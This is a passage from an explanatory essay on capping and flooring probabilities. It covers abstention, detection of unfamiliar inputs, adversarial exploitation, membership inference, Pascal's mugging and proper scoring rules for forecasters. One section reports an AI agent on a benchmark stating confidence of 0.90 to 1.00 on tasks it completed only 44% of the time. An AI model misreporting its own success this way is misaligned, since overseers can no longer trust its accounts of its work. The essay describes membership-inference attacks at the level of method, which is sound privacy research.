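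In a simulation of a system with an AUROC of 0.71, 75 of 100 answers are right and 25 are wrong. To reduce the share of wrong answers among those it gives to 5%, the system must withhold 52% of the right answers, which leaves 36 right answers and about two wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of the right answers. Clipping cannot improve these figures, because it never moves a right answer above a wrong one in the confidence ranking.

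### Hard facts and easy questions

The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering to measure how often models guess when they could have declined. Each model is told that it should answer only if it is confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered partly correctly or declined.

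In 2025 the two most accurate models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, had rates of 81% and 64%. The latest models, tested on an updated version of the benchmark, differ greatly. The October figures below are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Month of test report | Hallucination rate |
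|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

A low rate does not mean that a model has more knowledge. The benchmark's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and had a rate of 50%, which implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had 58 right and about 5 wrong. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about 21% of Opus's answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's.

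The benchmark does not require models to state their confidence, so its results cannot show how confident they would have said they were in their guesses. The results do show that a model can avoid frequent guessing, since Argon gave only about two wrong answers per 100 questions, though it answered just 48 correctly.

Questions that are unfamiliar to a model can look easy to a person. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They used only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right over repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

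About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where giving the models more time to reason helped much less than it did on text. A designer therefore cannot identify the inputs that need caution by difficulty alone. Asking a question several times, in slightly different forms, can reveal unreliability that is not apparent from a single confident answer. Yona and colleagues cite a method based on this idea, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning, with an average AUROC of 0.79.

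### Why clipping leaves the fault in place

Suppose a program files a photograph automatically when the classifier's confidence is at least 0.95 and sends the others to a person. The classifier labels a photograph of a teapot "cat" with confidence 0.9999. Clipping lowers that to 0.99, which still passes the threshold. Lowering the cap below 0.95, or raising the threshold above 0.99, would send the teapot photograph to a person, but it would also send every photograph of a real cat, because no clipped confidence could reach the threshold.

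Clipping can remove a useful distinction. If a classifier usually labels real cats "cat" with confidence 0.99999 and labels a teapot "cat" with confidence 0.9995, a threshold of 0.9999 separates them. Capping confidence at 0.999, for example, would give both the same score.

A program that weighs costs may benefit more from the cap. If a correct label earns £1 and a wrong one loses £1,000, a confidence of 0.9999 gives an expected profit of about 90p, while 0.99 gives an expected loss of about £9. The cap therefore prevents the program from acting on the teapot, but also from acting on any cat, however clear the picture.

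A detector for unfamiliar inputs can give each of the two pictures its own mixing weight λ, the chance that none of the labels applies. In that case "cat" cannot be correct, so the fallback q is 0. If the detector gives the teapot a λ of 0.6, the confidence in "cat" falls from 0.9999 to 0.40 and the picture goes to a person. A clear photograph of a cat with a λ of 0.001 keeps a confidence of 0.9989 and passes.

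Rashid and colleagues compared several detectors by setting each one to accept 95% of familiar images and measuring the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. The table gives their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The density model measures how closely an image's internal features resemble those of the training images.

| Detector | Noise multiplied by 10,000 | Unfamiliar images of normal brightness |
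|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 100% | 51.1% |
| Density model | 0% | 38.0% |
| Extra label, without squares | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra label, with squares | 0% | 6.0% |

The theorem matters less for ordinary images than for extreme ones. The density model handles distant noise perfectly but misses more than a third of the unfamiliar images of normal brightness. The extra label without squares has no guarantee, but it does as well on those images as the version with a guarantee. Both versions were trained on unrelated images, which probably explains most of their advantage there.

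Suppose 10,000 photographs arrive and 1% are unfamiliar. A detector using the extra label with squares would accept about six of the 100 unfamiliar photographs, while one using ordinary confidence would accept 51. Either detector would also reject 495 of the 9,900 familiar photographs, which somebody would have to handle.

After this check, about one accepted photograph in 1,570 is still unfamiliar, so average confidence in the accepted labels should not exceed about 0.9994. If 10% of the incoming photographs were unfamiliar, the limit would be about 0.993. A designer can estimate this limit from the detector's error rate and the mix of inputs, but both may change. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, whose hundred labels are harder to tell apart, the same detector accepted 25.9% of unfamiliar images instead of 6.0%.

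## What adversaries gain from certainty, and what they gain from a floor

The limit of 0.9994 for accepted photographs depends on unfamiliar ones arriving by chance, but an adversary chooses what to send. Somebody who discovers a kind of photograph that the detector misses can send only that kind, and the classifier may then be wrong every time, however good its average record. Errors made with certainty are especially useful to an adversary. But a floor also helps adversaries, because it tells them the lowest probability the system can give to any claim they make.

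### Betting at certainty

Shimony and Kemeny objected to a credence of 1 because it makes a bet look fair when the buyer can only lose. An opponent does far more harm if the bet is large. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money a gambler should stake on a repeated bet to make it grow fastest in the long run. Suppose the bet gains £b for each £1 staked and wins with probability p. Staking a share f multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss, so the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

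p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is highest when

f = p − (1 − p)/b

With a probability of 0.6 and even money (b = 1), the gambler stakes 20% of their money. If f is negative, they should not bet. With a probability of 1, f equals 1 whatever the odds, so the gambler stakes everything they own, however small the possible winnings, and loses it all if the prediction is wrong.

| Confidence | Share staked at even money | Share staked to gain 2p per £1 |
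|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | nothing |
| 0.99 | 98% | 49% |
| 0.999 | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A cap at 0.99 protects a betting program from offers that would win it less than about 1p for each £1 staked, because it will refuse them. At even money the cap gives almost no protection, because the program still stakes 98% of its money, and two losses leave it with 0.04% of what it had. A rule limiting each bet to 5% of the program's money would leave it with 90% after two losses, even if its confidence were 1.

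An offer to bet against a statement can also be evidence that the statement is false. Suppose a program gives a statement a probability of 0.99, and a trader offers to bet against it. If the trader always makes such an offer when the statement is false, but only 1% of the time when it is true, the offer should lower the program's odds from 99:1 to about even. The program can make this update only if it starts below 1 and its designer thought to treat offers as evidence.

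### Inputs made to be misread

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier get it wrong, often by a change too small for a person to notice. The adversary searches for changes that raise the score of a wrong label, and can keep searching after the label flips until the confidence is very high. In that case, high confidence doesn't show that the input is sound, because the adversary was aiming for it.

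The harm from a false report of certainty depends on how the report is used. Suppose an insurer's program pays small claims automatically when a classifier gives a probability of exactly 1 that a photograph shows real damage, and sends the others to a person. A fraudster who finds one false photograph that scores 1 can keep submitting versions of it without anyone looking at them. With a cap at 0.999, the program could pay nothing automatically unless the insurer also lowered the threshold, which would make it easier for false photographs to qualify. Checking a random 5% of claims, whatever their confidence, would work better, because a hundred false claims would then have only about a 0.6% chance of all escaping a check.

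A cap is much more useful when a program combines several sources, because it can stop one source from overruling all the others. Suppose four detectors examine a file for malicious code, each starting from even odds, and the program multiplies their odds as if they were independent. Three detectors report odds of 10:1 that the file is malicious, but an adversary controls the fourth, which reports with certainty that it is harmless. The program accepts the file, because infinite odds outweigh any finite odds. If the program limits each detector to 99:1, the other three together give 1,000:1 and the fourth can reduce this only to about 10:1, so the file is still rated as probably malicious. An adversary who controlled two of five detectors could still get the file accepted, with combined odds of 9,801 to 1,000 that it is harmless.

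### What confidence reveals about training data

Confidence values can help an adversary find out whose records a system was trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record tries to work out whether it was in the training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on the records of cancer patients. Anyone who discovers that a person's record was among them learns that the person has cancer.

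These attacks exploit the near-certainty that training produces. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains that a network's outputs are usually more spread out for new examples than for those it was trained on. An attacker can therefore guess that any record scoring above a certain confidence was in the training set. Clipping doesn't necessarily prevent this. If training records typically score 0.9999 and new records 0.95, a cap at 0.99 narrows the gap, but a threshold of 0.97 still separates them.

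Early tests of limits on what a system reports had mixed results. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) attacked a classifier of shopping records that had 100 labels. The attack correctly judged whether a record was in the training data 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was unchanged when the classifier reported only the three highest confidence values, and fell to 89% when it reported only the highest. Rounding did stop a different attack, which used a recognition system's confidence scores to reconstruct the face of someone in its training data. That attack relied on very small changes in the scores, and it produced no recognisable face once the system rounded them to the nearest 0.05.

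Later work showed that membership inference doesn't need confidence values at all. The simplest method is to guess that a record is new whenever the classifier gets it wrong. With equal numbers of training records and new ones, this guess is right with probability

1/2 + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records)/2

The shopping classifier was right about 66% of new records. If it was right about all its training records, this method would succeed 67% of the time.

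Choquette-Choo and colleagues did better by measuring how much they had to change an input to flip its label. Training examples tend to lie farther from the boundary between two labels, so flipping their labels takes a larger change. In logistic regression, a simple two-label model, the distance to the boundary is the log odds divided by a constant, so measuring that distance recovers the information in the hidden confidence value.

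On small photographs, this attack did at least as well as one that saw every confidence value. On other kinds of data, it came within four percentage points using 10,000 queries. MemGuard, a defence that disguises confidence values but not labels, barely affected it. The networks had small training sets and overfitted badly, and every attack became weaker as the training set grew. Even so, the results are strong evidence that hiding confidence makes an attack take more work but does not prevent it. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) also expresses doubt that hiding confidence gives enough privacy.

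Only two defences substantially reduced the leak in these experiments. One was differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model, and the other was a strong penalty on large weights. Unlike a cap, which only limits the reported confidence, both change what the model learns.

Language models leak in similar ways. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) describes the probability a model gives a whole text as the standard signal of membership. But *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) found strong signals in the words a model gave low probabilities, which an upper limit on confidence would not change. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) used only models' output text and often matched or beat attacks with access to their internals, although the newer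 models tested, such as GPT-4o, were more resistant. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned the texts they were testing into multiple-choice questions. Their method had an average AUROC of 0.873 on six older models, including GPT-4o. The defences they tried weakened the attack but did not stop it.

### A floor under a thousand outcomes

A floor creates a new risk for any system that trades at its own stated probabilities. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 entrants will win a contest, and a program must give each entrant at least a 0.01 probability of winning. An adversary sells the program one ticket per entrant, each paying £1 if that entrant wins. The program pays at least 1p per ticket, or at least £10 in all, and gets back £1. This is a Dutch book, and the adversary can make it without knowing anything about the contest.

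Smaller sets of outcomes have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a program clips one of n exclusive outcomes to 1 − ε and the others to ε, the total is

(1 − ε) + (n − 1)ε = 1 + (n − 2)ε

The reported probabilities add up to exactly 1 for a yes-or-no question, but to more than 1 when there are three or more outcomes. With 500 outcomes and a floor of 0.001, they add up to about 1.5.

An adversary may also be able to choose the number of outcomes. A program might sensibly give a probability of 0.3 that a parcel will arrive tomorrow. But if the adversary asks about each of tomorrow's 1,440 minutes separately, a program with a floor of 0.001 must give answers that total at least 1.44. At those prices, it would pay at least £1.44 for a set of tickets that can return no more than £1.

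Normalising, or dividing every probability by the total, removes the Dutch book but also undoes the floor. Suppose the program clips its favourite in the contest to 0.99 and the other 999 entrants to 0.01. The total is 10.98, so normalising reduces the favourite to about 0.09 and each of the others to about 0.0009. The favourite has lost most of its probability without any evidence against it, and the others are below the floor again.

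Mixing does less damage if the fallback probabilities total 1. With λ = 0.02 and a fallback of 0.001 for each entrant, the mixed probabilities total 1 and a favourite can still reach 0.98, but the other entrants can fall far below 0.01. If a thousand exclusive outcomes each had a probability of at least 0.01, the total would be at least 10. A floor for n exclusive outcomes must therefore be no higher than 1/n, and well below that if the program is to favour one outcome strongly.

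### Pascal's mugging

An adversary who can choose the stakes can also exploit a floor when there are only two outcomes. Suppose a purchasing program assigns every promise at least a 0.001 probability of being kept, and buys whenever the expected gain exceeds the price. Anyone can get 5 units from it by promising to return more than 5,000, because the promise costs nothing to make and the program must value it at more than 5.

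Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) named this kind of problem after Blaise Pascal's argument that a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned it into a dialogue, in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal refuses because one in 1,000 was his credence for a promise of 100 livres, and he finds a promise of 20,000 much less believable.

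The table compares this response with a floor. It assumes that credence starts at 0.001 for a promise of 100 units and falls a hundredfold whenever the promise grows tenfold.

| Promise | Credence that falls | Expected gain | Expected gain with a floor of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00001 | 1,000 |

Larger promises have less expected value if the program's credence falls fast enough as promises grow, but with a floor their expected value rises without limit. The floor also prevents the program from learning from broken promises. Someone who wants 5 units only ever has to promise a little over 5,000, whereas under Laplace's rule they would have to promise more than 50,000 after 10,000 broken promises and none kept.

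In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", a mugger claims magical powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. His mistake was to give the same probability for promises of every size. That probability was a floor, though an extremely low one, and because Pascal had told the mugger what it was, the mugger could make a promise large enough to outweigh it.

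A program can escape the simplest form of the mugging by accident. If it also considers the chance that refusing will bring the same reward, the floor raises that chance to 0.001 as well. The two possibilities then cancel, and the program keeps its 5 units. But if slight evidence in the mugger's favour raises the chance of a reward for paying to 0.0011, and the promise is 100,000 units, the expected reward is 10 units higher for paying than for refusing, which is more than the 5 units the program would hand over.

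### Four replies to the mugger

Most of the philosophical literature considers muggers who succeed even though their target has no floor on its probabilities. The usual replies show what a program needs besides a low enough floor.

One reply is that probabilities must total 1. The claims "I will give you exactly 5,000", "exactly 5,001" and so on exclude one another, so no more than a thousand of them can have a probability of 0.001 or more. This rules out a fixed floor but doesn't prevent the mugging. If a prize of 2 has a probability of 1/2, a prize of 4 has 1/4, a prize of 8 has 1/8 and so on, the probabilities total 1, but each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. In Yudkowsky's original example, the promise can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. He assumed a prior that halves a claim's probability for each additional bit needed to describe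 it, and a few symbols can describe an enormous number.

A second reply is to cap utility, the measure of how good an outcome is. If nothing can be worth more than a million units, a program can refuse to pay 5 for any promise with a probability below one in 200,000. With a probability floor of 0.001, the cap would have to be 5,000 or less for the same refusal. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes an ethical problem with this approach. Near the cap, further happy lives add almost nothing, so avoiding a possible headache can count for more than an equal chance of creating a huge number of happy lives. This is a serious objection to bounded utility as a theory of morality, but it matters much less for a program that buys office supplies, because its owner can use only a limited amount.

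The economist Robin Hanson suggested a third reply, which Yudkowsky develops in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Few people can decide the fate of X others, so the prior probability of being one of them should be roughly 1/X. This penalty grows as fast as the promise, so a larger promise no longer helps the mugger. But a promise to save X lives is then worth about one life whatever X is, and that is still worth more than $5. Yudkowsky therefore combines Hanson's penalty with the one for complexity.

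Such a penalty can make a belief almost as hard to change as a prior of 0 would. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and the listener still refuses to believe that the mugger can save a googolplex of people (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). No evidence that a human brain could receive would be strong enough to overcome that prior. Raising the prior to 0.001 would let the evidence change the listener's mind, but the listener would then have paid the mugger before seeing any.

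Yudkowsky has the mugger argue for a floor by asking whether any human could make such a vast number of statements and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky used the same calibration test to argue against certainty in arithmetic, and he admits that nobody could pass it. He still won't pay, because raising the probability of every unlikely claim on those grounds would make his probabilities total more than 1. But he would reconsider his prior if he saw the sky open, since strong evidence for something he had thought almost impossible would suggest that he had misjudged it. He calls the problem "wide-open", and his proposal doesn't specify when a program should abandon its prior. Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) also considers human error, through a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

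The fourth reply is to ignore tiny probabilities when making decisions. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) defends this. According to Kosonen, Monton suggests ignoring probabilities below one in 2 quadrillion. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. A program with a floor of 0.001 could use neither threshold, because it never reports a probability that low.

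Ignoring small probabilities causes problems too. Someone can divide an outcome into parts until each part's probability falls below the threshold, much as an adversary can divide tomorrow into minutes to exploit a floor. Kosonen shows that combining gambles can push their probabilities below the threshold, after which a person may pay for something they could have kept for free. Small risks also add up, so if a program makes 100 million decisions and ignores a one-in-10-million chance of disaster in each, the expected number of disasters is about ten.

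In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unwelcome features. Reckless theories require giving up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. Timid theories permit passing up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. On any other theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. A program's designer can't avoid choosing among these features by changing the floor, but a high floor makes a reckless program much easier to exploit.

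A person can refuse Pascal's mugger without dismissing every warning about a large disaster. Price considers the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, a sufficiently terrible prediction could justify forbidding almost anything. He answers that people have to rely on the expertise of those giving the warning. The engineers who feared for *Challenger* had designed the part they expected to fail, while the mugger offered only his word.

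### Limiting the evidence instead

For a yes-or-no question, a designer cannot keep the upper limit, which restrains overconfidence, while removing the floor that muggers exploit. If a program may not report more than 0.999 for "this offer is a fraud", it must report at least 0.001 for "this offer is genuine".

A safer rule limits how far any one source can move the odds, as in the four-detector example, and leaves the final probability unrestricted. Suppose the purchasing program uses the falling credences in the table as its priors and caps each source's likelihood ratio at 99. A mugger's promise of 10,000 units has a prior probability of 10⁻⁷, which the mugger can raise only to about 10⁻⁵. The promise then has an expected value of about 0.1 units, so the program refuses to pay 5. A larger promise would be worth even less, because the prior falls faster than the promise grows.

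This limit also works in whatever order the evidence arrives, because it applies to each source's contribution, not to the running total. But an adversary can pretend to be several sources. Three accounts that vouch for the same promise, each at 99:1, multiply its odds by 970,299 and raise its probability to about 0.09, so the program would value the promise at almost 900 units. To prevent this, the program has to detect that the three accounts belong to one person and count them as one source.

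## How caps affect forecasting scores and training

People who run forecasting contests and engineers who train models to state their confidence both need a way to turn a probability and an outcome into a score. If forecasters are simply awarded the probability they gave to whatever happened, they can score higher by exaggerating. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die. A forecaster who honestly says 17% scores 0.83 on five rolls in six and 0.17 on the other, an average of 0.72. Saying 5% raises the average to 0.80. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

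### The log and Brier scores

Most evaluations use one of two proper scoring rules, the log loss or the Brier score. If a forecaster reports a probability r for an event, the log loss is −ln r when the event happens and −ln(1 − r) when it does not. The Brier score is (1 − r)² when the event happens and r² when it does not. Lower is better for both, though many websites reverse the sign of the log loss and call the result the log score.

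If an event has true probability p and the system reports r, the expected log loss is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope, (r − p)/(r(1 − r)), is zero only at r = p. The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so both scores are lowest when the system reports the true probability. The Brier score for a single forecast is at most 1, but log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches 0.

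| Confidence in a false statement | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.810 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.998 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

If a forecaster reports 1 for an event that doesn't happen, its average log loss becomes infinite, however good its other forecasts are. Under the Brier score, the penalty for that report is only about 0.02 higher than for a report of 0.99.

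Even a careful forecaster can incur an infinite log loss. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) considers a forecaster who reports the frequency observed so far for an event with a probability of 0.3 on each trial. After ten trials, there is a 2.8% chance that the event has never happened. The forecaster then reports 0, and the loss is infinite if the event happens on the next trial. More trials shrink that 2.8% chance but never eliminate it, so the expected log loss is infinite at every sample size. Adding half an occurrence and half a non-occurrence to the record, as the Jeffreys prior does, keeps the loss finite. With this adjustment, the forecaster reports 0.045 after ten trials without the event, and less as more such trials follow.

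### Metaculus's limits

Metaculus prevents infinite penalties by restricting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Its Baseline score rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast would earn 100. If r is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome,

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ r)

The limits make the best possible score +99.9 and the worst −897. The median score was +17 in November 2023, so one mistake at the limit cancels the points from about 53 median forecasts. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 1.3 points if the forecast is right and subtracts 332 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only if fewer than about one in 255 such forecasts is wrong. The site's Peer score, which compares a forecaster's log score with everyone else's, runs from −691 to +691. A forecaster gets +691 only by giving 99.9% to the correct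 outcome when everyone else gave it 0.1%.

On a continuous question, such as the date of an event, the forecaster draws a curve over the possible answers. A narrow curve in the wrong place can be almost zero at the true answer. Metaculus therefore adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every curve, which is similar to mixing the forecast with a flat distribution that gets about 1% of the weight. Scores then run from −230 to +183. If the question has n separate possible values, the minimum for each is 0.01/n, so the minimums add up to 0.01 for any n.

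Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts have the best expected score, but they do not always give a forecaster the best chance of ranking first. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a series of coins that all have the same probability of landing heads, either 2/3 or 1/3, depending on a hidden fair toss. An honest forecaster says 0.5 for every coin and has a log loss of 0.69 per coin. A gambler who always says 2/3 has an expected loss of 0.64 per coin if the true probability is 2/3 and 0.87 if it is 1/3. If another gambler always says 1/3, one of the two will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster in a long series. A cap would not prevent this, because neither gambler reports a probability near 0 or 1.

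### Capping the report and flooring the score

Metaculus limits the probabilities forecasters may report. A designer could instead accept any report and limit the penalty, but forecasters may then expect a better score from misreporting their beliefs. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* proves that when reports are capped, the best policy for log loss is to report the true probability, or the nearest allowed value if the true probability is outside the limits.

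*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows what goes wrong when the floor is on the score. Its floored log score treats any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001, so the loss never exceeds 6.908. If an event has a true probability of 0.9995, reporting 1 then gives a lower expected loss (about 0.0035) than reporting 0.9995 (about 0.0040).

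- Reporting 0.9995 has an expected loss of 0.9995 × 0.0005 + 0.0005 × 6.908 ≈ 0.00395.
- Reporting 1 has an expected loss of 0.9995 × 0 + 0.0005 × 6.908 ≈ 0.00345.

A scoring floor, though introduced to cope with false certainty, encourages it. When a forecaster's true doubt is at or below the floor, claiming certainty removes the small loss if the event happens and adds nothing if it doesn't. The incentive also covers some doubts above the floor. With a floor of 0.001, a forecaster whose true doubt is below about 0.0027 gets a better expected score by reporting no doubt.

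Clipping the whole forecast before scoring it avoids this problem. With a cap of 0.999, a report of 1 gets the same score as a report of 0.999, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate. The drawback is that they also have no reason to distinguish 0.9995 from 1. Ye and colleagues used the Brier score for their main experiments, which needs no floor because it cannot exceed a fixed maximum.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

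Paleka and colleagues report that an automated search system records the wrong outcome for 1–5% of forecasting questions. They prove that when some outcomes are recorded incorrectly, clipping can improve even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's log loss.

Suppose the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the scorekeeper records each outcome wrongly with probability η. The scorekeeper will record an event of true probability p as having happened with probability

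A(p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

A forecaster who reports p has an expected log loss of 1/2 + η. If the forecaster clips at t, every forecast below t becomes t, and the best single number for that group is the share of its events that the scorekeeper records as having happened. The true probabilities in the group average t/2, so

t = η + (1 − 2η)t/2

t = 2η/(1 + 2η)

The same argument applies at the top of the scale. With an error rate of η = 0.02, the best clip is about 0.038, which keeps reports between 3.8% and 96.2%. The best clip is 0.020 at an error rate of 1% and 0.091 at 5%.

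Reporting A(p) scores better still. The log score is proper for the outcome that the scorekeeper records, so the best report is the probability that the scorekeeper will record the event as having happened. A(p) is the mixing formula with λ = 2η and a fallback of one half. It lowers a report of 0.9 to 0.884, while clipping leaves 0.9 unchanged even though recording errors affect that forecast too.

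| Report when η = 0.02 | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| True probability p | 0.5200 |
| p clipped at 0.038 | 0.5192 |
| A(p) | 0.5186 |

Neither correction belongs in a forecast that people will act on. If a dam has a 0.01% chance of failing this year and the scorekeeper errs 2% of the time, a forecast of about 2% will score best, but the people living below the dam need the 0.01% figure. Under the Brier score, the correction is almost unnecessary, because at this error rate a forecaster who reports the true probability loses at most 0.0004 on average compared with one who reports A(p).

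### Margins in recent research

Researchers who clip forecasts away from 0 and 1 to keep the log loss finite choose very different margins. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting readable rules from classifiers, uses 10⁻¹⁵ and also gives Brier scores, which do not depend on the margin. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses 10⁻⁶ to score the confidence an AI agent states at each step of a task. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.001 in training. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) averages forecasts from several language models and clips the result at 0.05.

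| Source | Margin | Log loss if wrong at the limit | Log loss if right at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RCProb* | 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Raghu and colleagues | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| Turtel and colleagues | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| Aitchison and colleagues | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.051 |

The margin can largely determine how bad a system looks. Raghu and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 4 31B on 201 tasks from Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. The model's stated confidence clustered at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, but it completed only 44% of the tasks. Its average log loss was 5.66 higher than that of a constant forecast equal to its success rate. Most of that gap must come from reports of 1 on tasks the model failed, each of which had a log loss of 13.8. With a margin of 0.05, the model's average loss would have been at most about 1.0 higher than the constant forecast's.

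The model would have been just as misleading, since it would still have reported 0.90 or 0.95 for tasks it usually failed. Recalibrating it against its results on other tasks did improve it, changing the three values to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47 and bringing the average loss very slightly below the constant forecast's.

Aitchison and colleagues used a much wider margin in their study of AI crowds, which tested combinations of models on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Their conclusions were the same without the clip. An average of several forecasts reaches 0 or 1 only if every one of them does, so averaging already gave some protection against those extremes. But a margin of 0.05 limits even a perfect forecaster to 92.6 Baseline points per question.

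### What a cap costs

Suppose a statement has a true probability of 0.9999 and a cap makes the system report 0.99. The expected log loss rises about tenfold, from 0.0010 to 0.0105, which lowers the expected score on Metaculus's Baseline scale by 1.4 points per question. The expected Brier score rises by only 0.0001, so someone who judges a cap by Brier scores may conclude that it does no harm. Paleka and colleagues criticise the Brier score for this insensitivity, pointing out that no amount of skill with very rare events can make up for failing to tell a 40% chance from a 60% one.

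A cap of 0.99 may help if the system is overconfident when it reports 0.9999. Compared with reporting 0.99, reporting 0.9999 lowers the penalty by 0.00995 when the statement is true and raises it by 4.605 when the statement is false. These effects balance if about one such statement in 464 is false, so the designer should remove the cap only if errors are rarer than that. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 1,400 cases without an error, which a system that forecasts elections may never have.

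Caps worsen scores more when a question has many unlikely answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a separate yes-or-no question for each of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who knows nothing gives each cardinal 1%. A better-informed one gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. Only the first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the second is clearly more useful and gets a better log loss.

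| Forecaster | Total log loss over 100 questions |
|---|---|
| Knows nothing, no cap | 5.60 |
| Well informed, no cap | 3.20 |
| Well informed, floor of 0.01 | 3.68 |
| Well informed, floor of 0.05 | 7.60 |

With a floor of 0.05, the well-informed forecaster does worse than one who knows nothing and has no floor.

### Forecasts that are too timid

A cap moves extreme forecasts towards 0.5, and pooled forecasts are often already too close to 0.5. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds and each finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. Both report 0.9, so their average is 0.9. Someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 81:1, or a probability of 0.988, which a cap at 0.95 would prevent them from reporting.

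Moving a pooled forecast away from one half to correct for this is called extremizing. The Good Judgment Project did it with averages of human forecasts in a tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored in the early 2010s. Platt scaling, the method that Raghu and colleagues used to lower their agent's confidence, can also raise it. It uses past results to choose a and b in the formula

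new log odds = a + b × old log odds

Platt scaling with a = 0 and b = 2 changes a forecast of 0.7 to 0.845 and one of 0.9 to 0.988. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that combines ten AI forecasts per question. The paper found that Platt scaling improved the system's results enough to match those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

The right value of b depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If the two forecasters in the example had read the same article, 0.9 would have been correct and extremizing would have made the forecast worse. Aitchison and colleagues found that most leading language models make highly correlated forecasts, so forecasts from five models may reflect little more evidence than a forecast from one.

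Extremizing and capping can be used together, because a system may be underconfident at 0.7 and overconfident at 0.999. Extremizing with b = 2 turns a forecast of 0.99 into 0.9999, which few forecasters of world events could justify. A designer can extremize first and then clip, so that the cap changes only the most extreme results.

### Training language models with proper scores
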